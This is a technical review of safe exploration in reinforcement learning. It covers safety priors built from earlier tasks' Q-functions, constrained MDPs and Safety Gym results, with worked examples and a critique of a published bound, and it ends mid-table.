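# Safe exploration with learned safety priors in continuous-control reinforcement learning

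## Why exploration is dangerous in continuous spaces, and what a safety prior is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Its errors are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot they can wreck the machine or hurt somebody. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent try unfamiliar actions without such harm. One approach is to give the agent a safety prior, which is some knowledge of danger that it has before it starts. Researchers have drawn safety priors from earlier tasks, recorded data and existing controllers.

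In one task from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks, a small robot has to drive to a goal marked on the floor, with circular hazards in its way. One actuator turns the robot and another moves it forwards or backwards. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) says the company released the suite to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 tasks with hazards or other things to avoid, for a point-like robot, a car and a four-legged walker. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode (one run of the task), so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a single safe route.

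### States, actions and values

At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r_t$. For the robot, the state includes its speed and the directions and distances of the goal and the hazards, and the action is two numbers between −1 and +1, one per actuator. In the Safety Gym experiment of *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021), the robot earns 1.0 for reaching the goal and 0.01 times the reduction in its distance to the goal. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, in each state.

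The agent's aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Discounting also keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite.

Most of the methods discussed later rest on the Q-function. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts, defines $Q^\pi(s,a)$ as the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ ever after. Its average over the policy's own actions is the value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$, and the difference $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of the action. If the policy earns 0.6 on average from some spot and driving straight ahead from there earns 0.2, driving straight ahead has an advantage of −0.4. The Q-function also obeys a consistency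 rule, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. Algorithms learn a Q-function by moving the left side slightly closer to the right side for each recorded transition.

Algorithms fall into two families according to where those transitions come from. On-policy methods learn only from data the current policy has just collected, and discard it after the update. Off-policy methods keep old transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. This works because, as OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* explains, the optimal Q-function must satisfy its Bellman equation for every possible transition, however the action was chosen. On a real robot, reusing data matters for safety as well as speed, because each new step is another chance to crash. An off-policy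 learner can also use logs from another controller.

### What changes when actions are continuous

An agent with a short list of actions can compare their Q-values to find the best one, sum over the list to compute an average, and exclude any action known to be dangerous. A robot with continuous controls has no such list, because each of its actuators accepts any number in a range.

The best-known difficulty is finding the maximum Q-value over all actions. DQN (deep Q-network), the algorithm of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), trains a neural network on replayed experience to learn a Q-function. As *Reward Machines* (2020) points out, the network has one output unit per possible action, so it cannot handle infinitely many actions. Dividing the range of actions into discrete settings helps little. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues calculate in *Continuous control with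 deep reinforcement learning* (2015) that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has $3^7 = 2187$ actions. Their algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), trains a second network, the actor $\mu(s)$, to output an action with a high Q-value, and uses $Q(s,\mu(s))$ in place of the true maximum. The actor learns by following the slope of the Q-function, so it may settle on an action that is better than similar actions but not the best overall.

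The mean over actions also needs an approximation, because the sum becomes an integral. The usual approach is to sample actions from the policy, as in soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards the policy for staying random as well as for doing the task. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) note in *Soft Actor-Critic* that a single sampled action gives an unbiased estimate of the state's value, but they train a separate network for that value because it can stabilize learning.

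Ruling out bad actions is the operation that matters most for safety. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) observe in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that when actions are discrete, one can train a classifier on old data to recognise violations of the safety requirement, then prune the actions it flags. A continuous space contains infinitely many actions, so an agent cannot check them one by one. It can sample a few and check those, which leaves most of the range unexamined, or it can assume that the safe actions form some simple shape and calculate the point in that shape nearest to its intended action. How well either method excludes unsafe actions depends on the accuracy of its approximation.

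### Why an agent fails before it learns not to

An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best can miss better ones, so DQN and DDPG both add randomness. DQN uses an epsilon-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value. DDPG adds noise to the actor's output. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that changes gradually from step to step, which suits machines with inertia, but OpenAI reports that plain Gaussian noise works just as well. OpenAI's implementation also starts training with uniformly random actions, for 10,000 steps by default.

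Other algorithms put the randomness into the objective. SAC maximises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\right]$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the policy's choices are and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. PPO (proximal policy optimization), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is an on-policy method that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, while a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than about 20% in one update. It can carry an entropy bonus as well.

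None of these methods accounts for where the hazards are. A random swerve that is harmless on open floor can send the robot into a hazard it is passing closely, yet the noise is the same in both places.

Penalising the agent for failures does not solve this problem. Dalal and colleagues argue that an agent starting from a random policy cannot guarantee safety early in training, even with a reward carefully shaped to punish bad states, because it must violate the constraints often enough for the penalty to spread through its value estimates. Under the Bellman equation, the first time the robot drives into a hazard, the penalty changes the estimate for the last action before the edge. The estimate for the action before that changes only when the agent next replays or revisits that earlier transition, and so on backwards. A fast-moving robot may be unable to avoid the hazard from several steps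 away, so the penalty must propagate back at least that far. The agent must also learn to avoid hazards on the left and right, at high and low speeds. Neural networks generalise across some of these cases, but only with a lot of data. Haarnoja and colleagues write that even relatively simple tasks can take millions of steps. At one hazard entry per thousand steps, a million steps would include a thousand entries.

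### Cost budgets and failure probabilities

Penalties have a further weakness, which Ray and colleagues use to argue for keeping safety out of the reward altogether. Nobody can tell in advance which size of penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe agent, and too large a one may yield an agent that learns nothing, perhaps a robot that never leaves its starting spot. They propose the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the standard formulation instead. It adds a cost $c$, separate from the reward, and a budget $d$:

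$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 to every other step. The formulation is popular partly because expected total cost has the same mathematical structure as expected total reward (*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). An agent can therefore learn a Q-function for cost with the methods it already uses for reward. PPO-Lagrangian, a baseline in some of the experiments below, is PPO with a penalty coefficient on cost that rises while the agent is over its cost budget and falls while it is under.

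An expected cost, though, doesn't show how the cost is spread across episodes. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, each step in a hazard costs 1, and the budget is 25. One policy spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode. Another avoids hazards in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all of the fortieth in one. Both have an expected cost of 25 and satisfy the CMDP's constraint. But if a single contact with a hazard destroys the robot, only the failure rate matters, and it is 100% for the first policy and 2.5% for the second.

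The alternative is to limit the probability of failure directly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the two constraints side by side and write this one as

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in \bar{\mathcal{C}} \text{ for all } t \le T\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of safe states, $T$ the length of the episode and $\delta$ the failure rate one is prepared to accept. They note that a suitable choice of cost can make the budget imply the probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the chance of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of them, so a budget of $d = 0.025$ does guarantee a failure rate of at most 2.5%. The reverse does not hold, as the policy that sits in a hazard once in forty episodes shows.

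Stricter versions limit the total cost itself instead of its average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the total cost to stay below its limit with probability one, including during training. A CMDP is equally strict when its budget is zero, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if the probability of incurring any cost is zero. For this reason, *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit of all its baseline algorithms to zero in its experiments, which use the newer *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) suite. An algorithm may still exceed that limit.

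### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but does not restrict what the agent does while it is still looking for one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged. Safe exploration requires the policy $\pi_n$ that the agent runs in episode $n$ to meet the constraint for every $n$, including the first. The agent may still drive poorly in the early episodes, provided it meets the constraint.

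Ray and colleagues measured both kinds of safety and found that they can differ widely. They trained several algorithms on all 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks and scaled the results so that ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, scores 1. By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded its budget by only 0.026, but its cost rate, the average cost per step over the whole of training, was 0.245. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the cost rate also counts cost that the budget allows. Still, an agent whose final policy was nearly within its limit had incurred about a quarter as much cost during training as an agent with no limit. It had also given up most of the reward, with a return of 0.24. Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm designed to enforce the constraint at each update, did worse on safety, with a final policy 0.593 over budget and a cost rate of 0.646.

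### What a safety prior is

A better exploration rule cannot close this gap by itself. Vignola and colleagues argue on logical grounds that without some assumption about how the environment behaves, nobody can certify any policy as safe, so requiring safety from the first episode is not a well-posed problem. The agent therefore has to start with some assumption about its environment.

A safety prior is knowledge of which actions are dangerous, learned in an earlier source task and used to restrict exploration in a new target task. Some priors are Bayesian, but the term doesn't require it. For the robot, the source might be a floor with one arrangement of hazards, and the target another floor with a different goal. Ray and colleagues conjecture that this knowledge should transfer better than knowledge of how to do a job. A rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building,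 while a reward function for assembling one product may be useless for the next. The conjecture is plausible, but transfer has limits. If the robot carries a heavier load, its braking distance grows, so an approach speed that was safe in the source task can become unsafe. The prior is then out-of-distribution, meaning that it is applied to situations unlike its training data, where its predictions are unreliable.

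Learning the prior can itself involve failures. Dalal and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each of which ended at a time limit or a violation. Failures during pretraining do no damage if they happen in a simulator or are already recorded in old logs, but if neither is available, someone has to collect them on the real machine.

The knowledge can take several forms. It may be a Q-function from earlier tasks, since an action that was disastrous in all of them is probably a bad idea in the next. It may be a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the risk of future failure from a state, usually given an action, so that the agent can reject actions whose risk is above a threshold. Dalal and colleagues instead learn a model that predicts how an action will change a safety signal one step ahead, where the signal is a measurable quantity such as the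 distance to the nearest obstacle. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior policy, obtained from recorded data or a simulator, that is safe but usually not very good at the task. A prior policy gives the agent an action, whereas the other three only evaluate proposed actions, so the agent must still find an acceptable one among infinitely many.

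## Building a safety prior from the Q-functions of earlier tasks

The Q-functions an agent has learned on earlier tasks in the same place record which actions turned out badly. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) proposes turning them into a safety prior. The tasks share their states, actions and dynamics (the way actions change the state) and differ only in reward, as when a robot has to reach different goals on one floor. An action that is bad for every goal, such as driving into a wall, is probably unsafe in the next task too, whereas driving east is bad only for some goals. The agent needs no cost signal and no safe policy to start from.

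### From Q-functions to penalties

Suppose the agent has the optimal Q-functions $Q_1^*, \dots, Q_N^*$ of $N$ source tasks. The algorithm works through recorded transitions one at a time. For each transition, from state $s$ through action $a$ to state $s'$, it first measures how bad the action was in each task. Karimpanal and colleagues define the undesirability of an action as the size of its advantage, which is how far it falls short of the best action in that state. They then divide by the value of the best action:

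$$w_i(s,a) = \left| \frac{Q_i^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')}{\max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')} \right|$$

The best action scores 0. To see whether the tasks agree, the algorithm converts the $N$ scores into positive weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function, and computes the normalised entropy of the weights:

$$w_i' = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_i w_i' \ln w_i'$$

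The entropy is 1 when every task gives the action the same score, and close to 0 when a single task has almost all the weight. It cannot tell an action that every task rates as terrible from one that every task rates as excellent, because both produce equal weights. So the algorithm multiplies it by the mean score $\mu$ and selects the action only if

$$\mathcal{H} \cdot \mu > t$$

for some threshold $t$. A lower threshold selects more actions and gives a more cautious prior.

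A selected action needs a penalty, and the algorithm gets one by running the Bellman equation backwards: subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an optimal Q-value leaves the reward. The pseudo-reward $r_P$ is a weighted sum of the rewards inferred from all the tasks:

$$r_P(s,a,s') = \sum_i w_i' \left[ Q_i^*(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i^*(s',a') \right]$$

The algorithm caps $r_P$ at a magnitude of 1 and sets it to 0 for every action it did not select. It then learns a Q-function for these pseudo-rewards, the prior $Q_P$, by ordinary Q-learning with a step size $\alpha$:

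$$Q_P(s,a) \leftarrow Q_P(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r_P + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_P(s',a') - Q_P(s,a) \right]$$

Q-learning is off-policy, so the agent can learn $Q_P$ from whatever it does while working on another task. This takes extra memory to store the Q-functions and, with a finite action set $\mathcal{A}$, at most $N|\mathcal{A}|$ queries to them per transition, regardless of the number of states. When the agent later explores a target task, it usually rejects actions whose $Q_P$ is below the average for that state.

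In most states, the agent can always continue with unselected actions, so its best return under the pseudo-rewards is 0. The recursive formula for $Q_P$ then reduces to the penalty for a selected action and 0 for any other. Negative values spread back to earlier states only where every possible continuation includes a selected action, for example when a robot is moving too fast to stop.

Karimpanal and colleagues also tried the reverse, looking for actions that are good in every task by measuring each action against the worst one instead of the best. This worked in a grid where they placed the same small reward in all the tasks. They recommend against it in general, because an agent that keeps following such a prior may explore too little.

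### A collision, worked through

The main test environment is a grid of 21 by 24 cells with obstacles, where the agent moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Bumping into an obstacle earns −1 and leaves the agent where it was, and every other move earns −0.1. The discount factor is 0.95. The experiments add a random displacement of up to 0.2 of a cell to each move, which the following example ignores.

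One step from the goal, the state value is 1. Two steps away it is $-0.1 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.85$, and the same rule gives 0.71 at three steps and 0.57 at four. Suppose the agent stands next to a wall, and the goals of three source tasks are two, three and four steps away. In the first task, bumping into the wall has a Q-value of $-1 + 0.95 \times 0.85 = -0.19$. This is 1.04 below the Q-value of the best action, and dividing that gap by the state value of 0.85 gives $w_1 = 1.23$. The other two tasks give 1.46 and 1.80.

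The softmax weights are 0.25, 0.31 and 0.44, and their normalised entropy is 0.97, so the tasks largely agree. Multiplying this entropy by the mean score of 1.50 gives 1.46, well above the threshold of 0.35 that Karimpanal and colleagues used in this grid. The inferred reward is $-0.19 - 0.95 \times 0.85 = -1$ in the first task, and it is also −1 in the other two. This is the exact penalty for a collision, which the algorithm recovered without being given a definition of a collision.

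### Where the scaling fails

The result depends heavily on how far away the goals are. The table gives the scores, calculated from the same rewards, of a collision and of a harmless step directly away from the goal.

| Steps to goal | State value | Score of a collision | Score of a step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.46 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 4.92 | 1.05 |
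| 9 | −0.01 | 103 | 19.9 |
| 30 | −1.32 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

If the third goal in the example is nine steps away instead of four, the penalty for getting there almost exactly cancels the reward for arriving. The state value is then about −0.01, and dividing by it inflates the collision's score to 103. The softmax gives practically all the weight to that task, so the entropy drops to nearly zero and the product to about $10^{-40}$. As a result, the algorithm doesn't select the collision, even though it is bad in all three tasks.

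The algorithm also misses the collision when the third goal is eight or ten steps away, as it does at nine, with products of 0.008 and 0.027. At seven and eleven steps, the products are 0.57 and 0.59, and it detects the collision. Each source goal is therefore surrounded by a ring, three cells wide, in which the algorithm can miss collisions. On open floor, this ring contains up to 108 of the grid's 504 cells.

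Karimpanal and colleagues state that the score has an upper limit, which is 2 for these rewards, and advise choosing $t$ below it. They derive the limit by combining the lowest possible Q-value with the highest possible state value. But the state value is also the score's denominator, so the score grows without limit as the state value approaches zero.

The undivided advantage would have worked better here. A collision has a Q-value between 0.90 and 1.05 below that of the best action, wherever it happens in the grid. For a harmless move the gap is never more than 0.29, because the agent can always step back, so any threshold between 0.29 and 0.90 would separate the two. If the source tasks had rewards on different scales, one could divide each task's advantages by a constant, such as the range of its Q-values.

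In the experiment, the agent first learned four source tasks with goals in different parts of the grid. Most of the actions that the algorithm then selected as unsafe would have caused collisions. That is encouraging about false alarms, but it doesn't show how many collisions the algorithm missed. Noise and imperfect Q-functions will have somewhat moved the rings where the state value is zero, but they can't have removed them, because the value is positive near a goal and negative far from it, so it must cross zero in between.

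### Bad for the task, or unsafe?

An action can be undesirable without being dangerous, so even a perfect measure of undesirability does not measure danger. If the three goals are two, three and four steps to the east, a step west scores 0.33, 0.37 and 0.44. The product is 0.38, just above the threshold, so the algorithm selects the step even though it is only unhelpful. The penalty is only −0.1, a tenth of the penalty for a collision, but in a cell with no wall beside it, this is enough to put the step below the average $Q_P$, and the agent will mostly avoid it.

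More varied goals help, but the scaling can undo this benefit. If the third goal lies to the west, the step west is the best action for that task and scores 0, which lowers the product to 0.23. With two goals seven steps to the east and one to the west, however, the scores are 1.05, 1.05 and 0, and the product is 0.64. The algorithm then selects a move straight towards one of its source goals. The entropy is still 0.92, because a softmax stays close to uniform when scores differ by only about 1.

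The same confusion arises in learning from demonstrations. In inverse constraint learning, an algorithm sees an expert's behaviour, usually knows the reward the expert was pursuing, and infers which higher-reward behaviour the expert must have been avoiding. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that with a single task this tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. They tested this on ten tasks in a maze, using a simulated four-legged robot that could walk through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. A neural network trained on demonstrations of one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then taking their average or maximum also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks together roughly recovered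 the maze.

Karimpanal and colleagues also combine functions that the agent learned separately, but Q-functions give them more information than demonstrations would. A Q-function covers actions that the agent tried and found to be bad, while a demonstration contains only the actions that the expert chose.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) shows in a small grid experiment how far differing goals can help. The algorithm learned from experts who preferred grass and others who preferred rocks, none of whom could enter water, without being told which expert was which. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some dry cells that no expert had visited. On average over 50 repetitions, 87% of the cells it marked were really forbidden, and it found 95.5% of the forbidden cells. The algorithm has a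 threshold much like $t$. If the threshold is too high, the algorithm misses real obstacles, and if it is too low, the algorithm forbids cells that the experts merely disliked.

The algorithm can also make the opposite error and miss a danger that the reward doesn't punish. If bumping into a wall earned the usual −0.1 instead of −1, it would score 0.17, 0.19 and 0.22 in the three tasks of the worked example. A harmless step away from the goals scores higher than that, so the algorithm would ignore the wall. The method therefore needs source rewards that punish the danger, though it doesn't need a separate cost signal. If a designer followed the advice of Ray, Achiam and Amodei and kept safety out of the reward, the algorithm would find little or nothing, and would have to work from Q-functions for cost instead.

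### Supplying the safety signal directly

Some recent multi-task methods avoid this ambiguity by telling the agent when it has violated a constraint. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) trains a safety critic that estimates the probability of staying safe indefinitely. If the critic rates a proposed action as too risky, a second policy, trained only for safety, chooses the action instead. In one experiment, each task gave a simulated running robot a target speed between 0 and 3, and the safety limit was 1.5. After training on 100 tasks, the agent kept violations near zero on 30 others, including those whose target was above the limit. Adding a Lagrangian penalty to an existing multi-task algorithm reduced violations but left them well above zero.

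The critic also receives an estimate of which task the agent is facing, since a state may be safe in one task and dangerous in another. But the speed limit was the same in every task, so the experiment doesn't test whether this works.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, use one policy that is safe in all the training tasks and a set of policies that are each nearly optimal for one of them. In a new task, the agent starts with the safe policy and gradually gives more probability to the most promising of the others. If the results differ from those expected from training, it drops that policy. They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs satisfies the constraint on expected cost. The tasks may differ in their dynamics, which Karimpanal and colleagues do not allow. However, the method requires a simulator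 in which violations do no harm, and a policy that is safe by some margin in every task. They test it only in a 7 by 7 grid.

### The price of good source Q-functions

Inferring a reward exactly requires an exact Q-function. If each Q-value may be wrong by up to 0.1, the inferred reward may be wrong by up to 0.195, because the formula subtracts one estimate from another. The inferred reward for a harmless move worth −0.1 could then be anywhere from −0.295 to +0.095. Karimpanal and colleagues accept that the equality seldom holds in practice and rely on the Q-functions being close to optimal. Neural networks make near-optimality harder to ensure, particularly for actions that rarely occur in the data. *CDCP* (2026), a paper on learning safe policies for several tasks from recorded data, identifies errors in the tasks' cost Q-values as an obstacle to guaranteeing safety.

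An agent also has to collide to learn an accurate value for a collision. The source agents in the grid learned by ordinary trial and error, with no prior to protect them. Because a table cannot generalise from one wall to another, they had to hit each wall from each side. A Q-function alone is still not enough to calculate the penalty, because the formula includes the state $s'$ that follows the action. $Q_P$ therefore has to learn from recorded collisions or new ones. The logs of the source tasks would be suitable, since all the tasks share the same dynamics.

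Constraints can be learned without collisions if the demonstrations are good enough. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations that are close to optimal. They fit a dynamics model to these and use it to generate similar behaviour that would have earned more reward. They treat this behaviour as evidence of a constraint, because a nearly optimal expert did not choose it. However, the reward must normally be known, and an expert who overlooked a better route would lead the method to infer a false constraint.

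### Moving the prior to a changed map

A prior learned on one map would be more useful if it still worked after the obstacles changed somewhat. Karimpanal and colleagues tested this on four altered versions of their grid. In three, they added or removed obstacles, and in the fourth they shifted most obstacles two cells up and to the right. On each map they learned a new prior twice, once from scratch and once starting from the old prior. They then compared the temporal-difference errors, which are the gaps between the two sides of the Bellman equation for $Q_P$.

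Starting from the old prior gave much lower initial errors on the first three maps but slightly higher ones on the shifted map. The researchers conclude that the prior transfers to some extent but not in general.

The shift is a harsh test for a prior that stores its penalties by position, because nearly every penalty ends up in the wrong cell. The prior might have transferred better if the robot sensed the direction and distance of obstacles, since a wall straight ahead would look the same after the shift. The errors measure how much the prior still has to learn, but Karimpanal and colleagues did not count how often an agent using the old prior would have collided on the new maps. The old Q-functions cannot supply the new penalties, because if a new wall blocks what used to be the best move, they still give that move a score of 0. The source tasks therefore have to be learned again on the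 new map before the prior can adapt to it.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) supports using safety knowledge from earlier tasks as a starting point in a setting with continuous actions. It transferred a learned representation of safety from a Safety Gym button task to a goal task. Keeping the representation fixed led to worse final performance than learning a new one, because costs arose in different places in the two tasks. Adjusting it during the goal task led to about the same final performance as learning a new one, and the agent met its constraint sooner.

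Changes in the robot itself raise a different problem, because a learned constraint can depend on the robot's dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy et al., 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failure states themselves. For a car approaching a tree, these include every position and speed from which it can no longer stop or turn in time. The result held approximately in simulations of two vehicles driving around an obstacle. The less agile vehicle had a larger region of inevitable failure, and the constraint learned from its demonstrations was also larger.

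Q-functions depend on the dynamics in the same way, because the value of an action depends on everything that follows from it. A prior learned on a sluggish robot would make an agile one needlessly cautious. Transferring a prior from an agile robot to a sluggish one is more dangerous during exploration, because an agent that only checks its next action against the prior would be warned too late to brake. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint from an agile vehicle can still yield a good policy for a sluggish one, provided the new policy is optimised over whole trajectories.

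## Using that prior with continuous actions: the theory and the results

An agent that has learned the prior $Q_P$ can use it to veto some of the actions it would otherwise try at random. In the method of Karimpanal and colleagues, the agent checks each proposed exploratory action with probability $\rho$ and rejects it if

$$Q_P(s,a) < \underset{a'}{\text{mean}}\; Q_P(s,a')$$

The agent then draws other actions at random until one passes. With the remaining probability $1-\rho$, it carries out its first proposal unchecked. This keeps every action possible in every state, which Q-learning needs in order to converge, but it also allows some dangerous actions. In a grid cell with a wall on one side, an agent exploring at random bumps into the wall on 25% of its exploratory steps. With a perfect prior and $\rho = 0.95$, the value used in the grid, it still hits the wall on 1.25% of them.

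The rule applies only to exploratory actions. The agent also takes greedy actions, the ones with the highest value under the Q-function it is learning for the new task, and early in training these can be just as dangerous. If all Q-values start at zero, every harmless move the agent tries far from the goal soon has a negative value, because each move gives a reward of -0.1. Moving into the wall still has a value of zero if the agent has never tried it, so the agent will choose that greedily. With the grid's step size of 0.05, one collision lowers the estimate by only about 0.05, so the agent may collide several times before it prefers another move.

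### A threshold relative to the average

The threshold moves with the other actions in the state. The table shows what this does to four made-up sets of $Q_P$ values.

| Situation | $Q_P$ of the four actions | Mean | Actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wall | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25 | The three harmless ones |
| Every action dangerous | −1, −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 | −0.85 | −0.8 and −0.7 |
| No danger, small errors in $Q_P$ | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 and 0.02 |
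| One severe danger, one mild | −1, −0.2, 0, 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 and both zeros |

The rule works as intended beside a single wall. When every action is dangerous, some still pass, because the best action never scores below the average. This helps a robot that is already inside one of Safety Gym's hazards (circles on the floor that it can drive through), because it has to do something and the rule favours the quicker ways out. But the robot picks at random among the actions that pass, so it may take one that scores −0.8 when one that scores −0.7 is available.

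On open floor, an exact $Q_P$ would be zero for every action, and the rule would reject nothing. But a neural network never gives exactly equal values, so the rule needlessly rejects about half the actions. The network's errors in a given state also change little between visits, so the agent keeps avoiding the same harmless moves. In the last row, the severe danger lowers the average so much that the rule allows the mild one.

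Karimpanal and colleagues chose the mean as the threshold so that the agent would take better-than-average actions. They note that a much higher threshold would restrict exploration and a much lower one would make little use of the prior. A fixed limit of −0.1, with the highest-valued action as a fallback if no action passes, would handle all four rows correctly. Someone would have to choose the limit, but its scale is known because the pseudo-rewards never exceed 1 in magnitude.

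### A hundred sampled actions

Continuous actions can't be listed one by one, either to average over them or to find the best one when building the prior. Karimpanal and colleagues therefore draw 100 actions uniformly from the range −1 to 1 and treat them as a discrete set. The method then works as it does in the grid.

Sampling 100 actions is usually enough to estimate the average. If 30% of the range has a $Q_P$ of −1 and the rest 0, the true mean is −0.3 and the standard error of the sample mean is about 0.05, so the rule will still separate the two groups. The rule can fail when safe actions are rare. If only 1% of the range is safe, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that all 100 samples miss it. Every sampled action then has a value of −1, none is below the average, and the agent can carry out any of them.

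The maximum is less reliable than the mean. For a robot with two actuators, the sampled action nearest to the best one is on average about 0.1 away from it, and the distance grows with the number of actuators. The best sampled value is therefore a little too low, which makes bad actions look less bad and the inferred penalties milder. Network errors tend to make that value too high, because the source agents seldom tried many of the 100 actions and a maximum tends to select the most overestimated value, but the two errors need not cancel. Source agents trained with DDPG also have an actor network, which is trained to output a high-valued action, so adding its output to the sample would improve the estimate with little extra computation.

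Uniform sampling also makes the threshold depend on how the engineers scaled the controls. Suppose accelerating has a $Q_P$ of −1, coasting −0.4 and braking 0. If these take up 20%, 40% and 40% of the range, the mean is −0.36 and the rule rejects coasting. If they take up 50%, 25% and 25%, the mean is −0.6 and coasting passes, although the robot and the hazard are the same. Ray and colleagues warn of this kind of sensitivity in methods that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and say that action scaling may deserve more thought than it usually gets.

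In the continuous setting, the prior's influence also fades. Its strength is multiplied by 0.95 each episode, so it falls to half after about 14 episodes, a tenth after 45 and a hundredth after 90. Over a whole run, its total influence is equivalent to 20 episodes at full strength. Fading protects the agent from a prior that wrongly forbids something useful. But in a run of 1,000 episodes, the prior has almost no effect for the last 900, so the agent must have learned about the hazards itself by then.

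### The theorem on unsafe exploration

For a finite set of actions, Karimpanal and colleagues derive how far the prior cuts the rate of unsafe exploratory actions relative to an epsilon-greedy agent. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions, $U$ the number that are unsafe in the current state, and $C$ the correctness of the prior, meaning the fraction of unsafe actions that it detects. The ratio of the two rates is

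$$1 - \frac{\rho\,(|A|C - U)}{|A| - U}$$

With 100 actions, 30 of them unsafe, $C = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.95$, the ratio is 0.19, a reduction of about four fifths. With $C = 0.2$ it is 1.14, which would mean a weak prior is worse than none, and with $C = 0$ it is 1.41. That can't be right in general, because a prior that rejects nothing leaves the agent unchanged, so the ratio should be 1.

The trouble is in the denominator. An epsilon-greedy agent explores with probability $\epsilon$ and then picks an unsafe action with probability $U/|A|$. When the agent consults the prior, $(1-C)U$ unsafe actions escape detection, and the proof divides this number by $|A| - U$. That would be the number of actions left if the prior had removed all the unsafe ones, but it has removed only the $CU$ that it detected. If it rejects no safe actions, $|A| - CU$ remain, and the ratio becomes

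$$1 - \rho + \rho\,\frac{(1-C)\,|A|}{|A| - CU} \;=\; 1 - \frac{\rho\, C\,(|A| - U)}{|A| - CU}$$

This gives 0.18 for $C = 0.9$ and 0.86 for $C = 0.2$, and it never exceeds 1. The correction makes little difference for a good prior, but it changes the result for a poor prior from an apparent harm to a modest benefit.

A prior can still do harm through false alarms, because each safe action it rejects raises the share of unsafe actions among those left. If it rejects a fraction $F$ of the safe actions, the total number of actions left is $(1-C)U + (1-F)(|A|-U)$. The next table compares the published formula with the corrected one, first without false alarms and then with half of the safe actions rejected. It uses the same 100 actions, 30 of them unsafe.

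| Correctness $C$ | Published formula | Corrected, no false alarms | Corrected, half of safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
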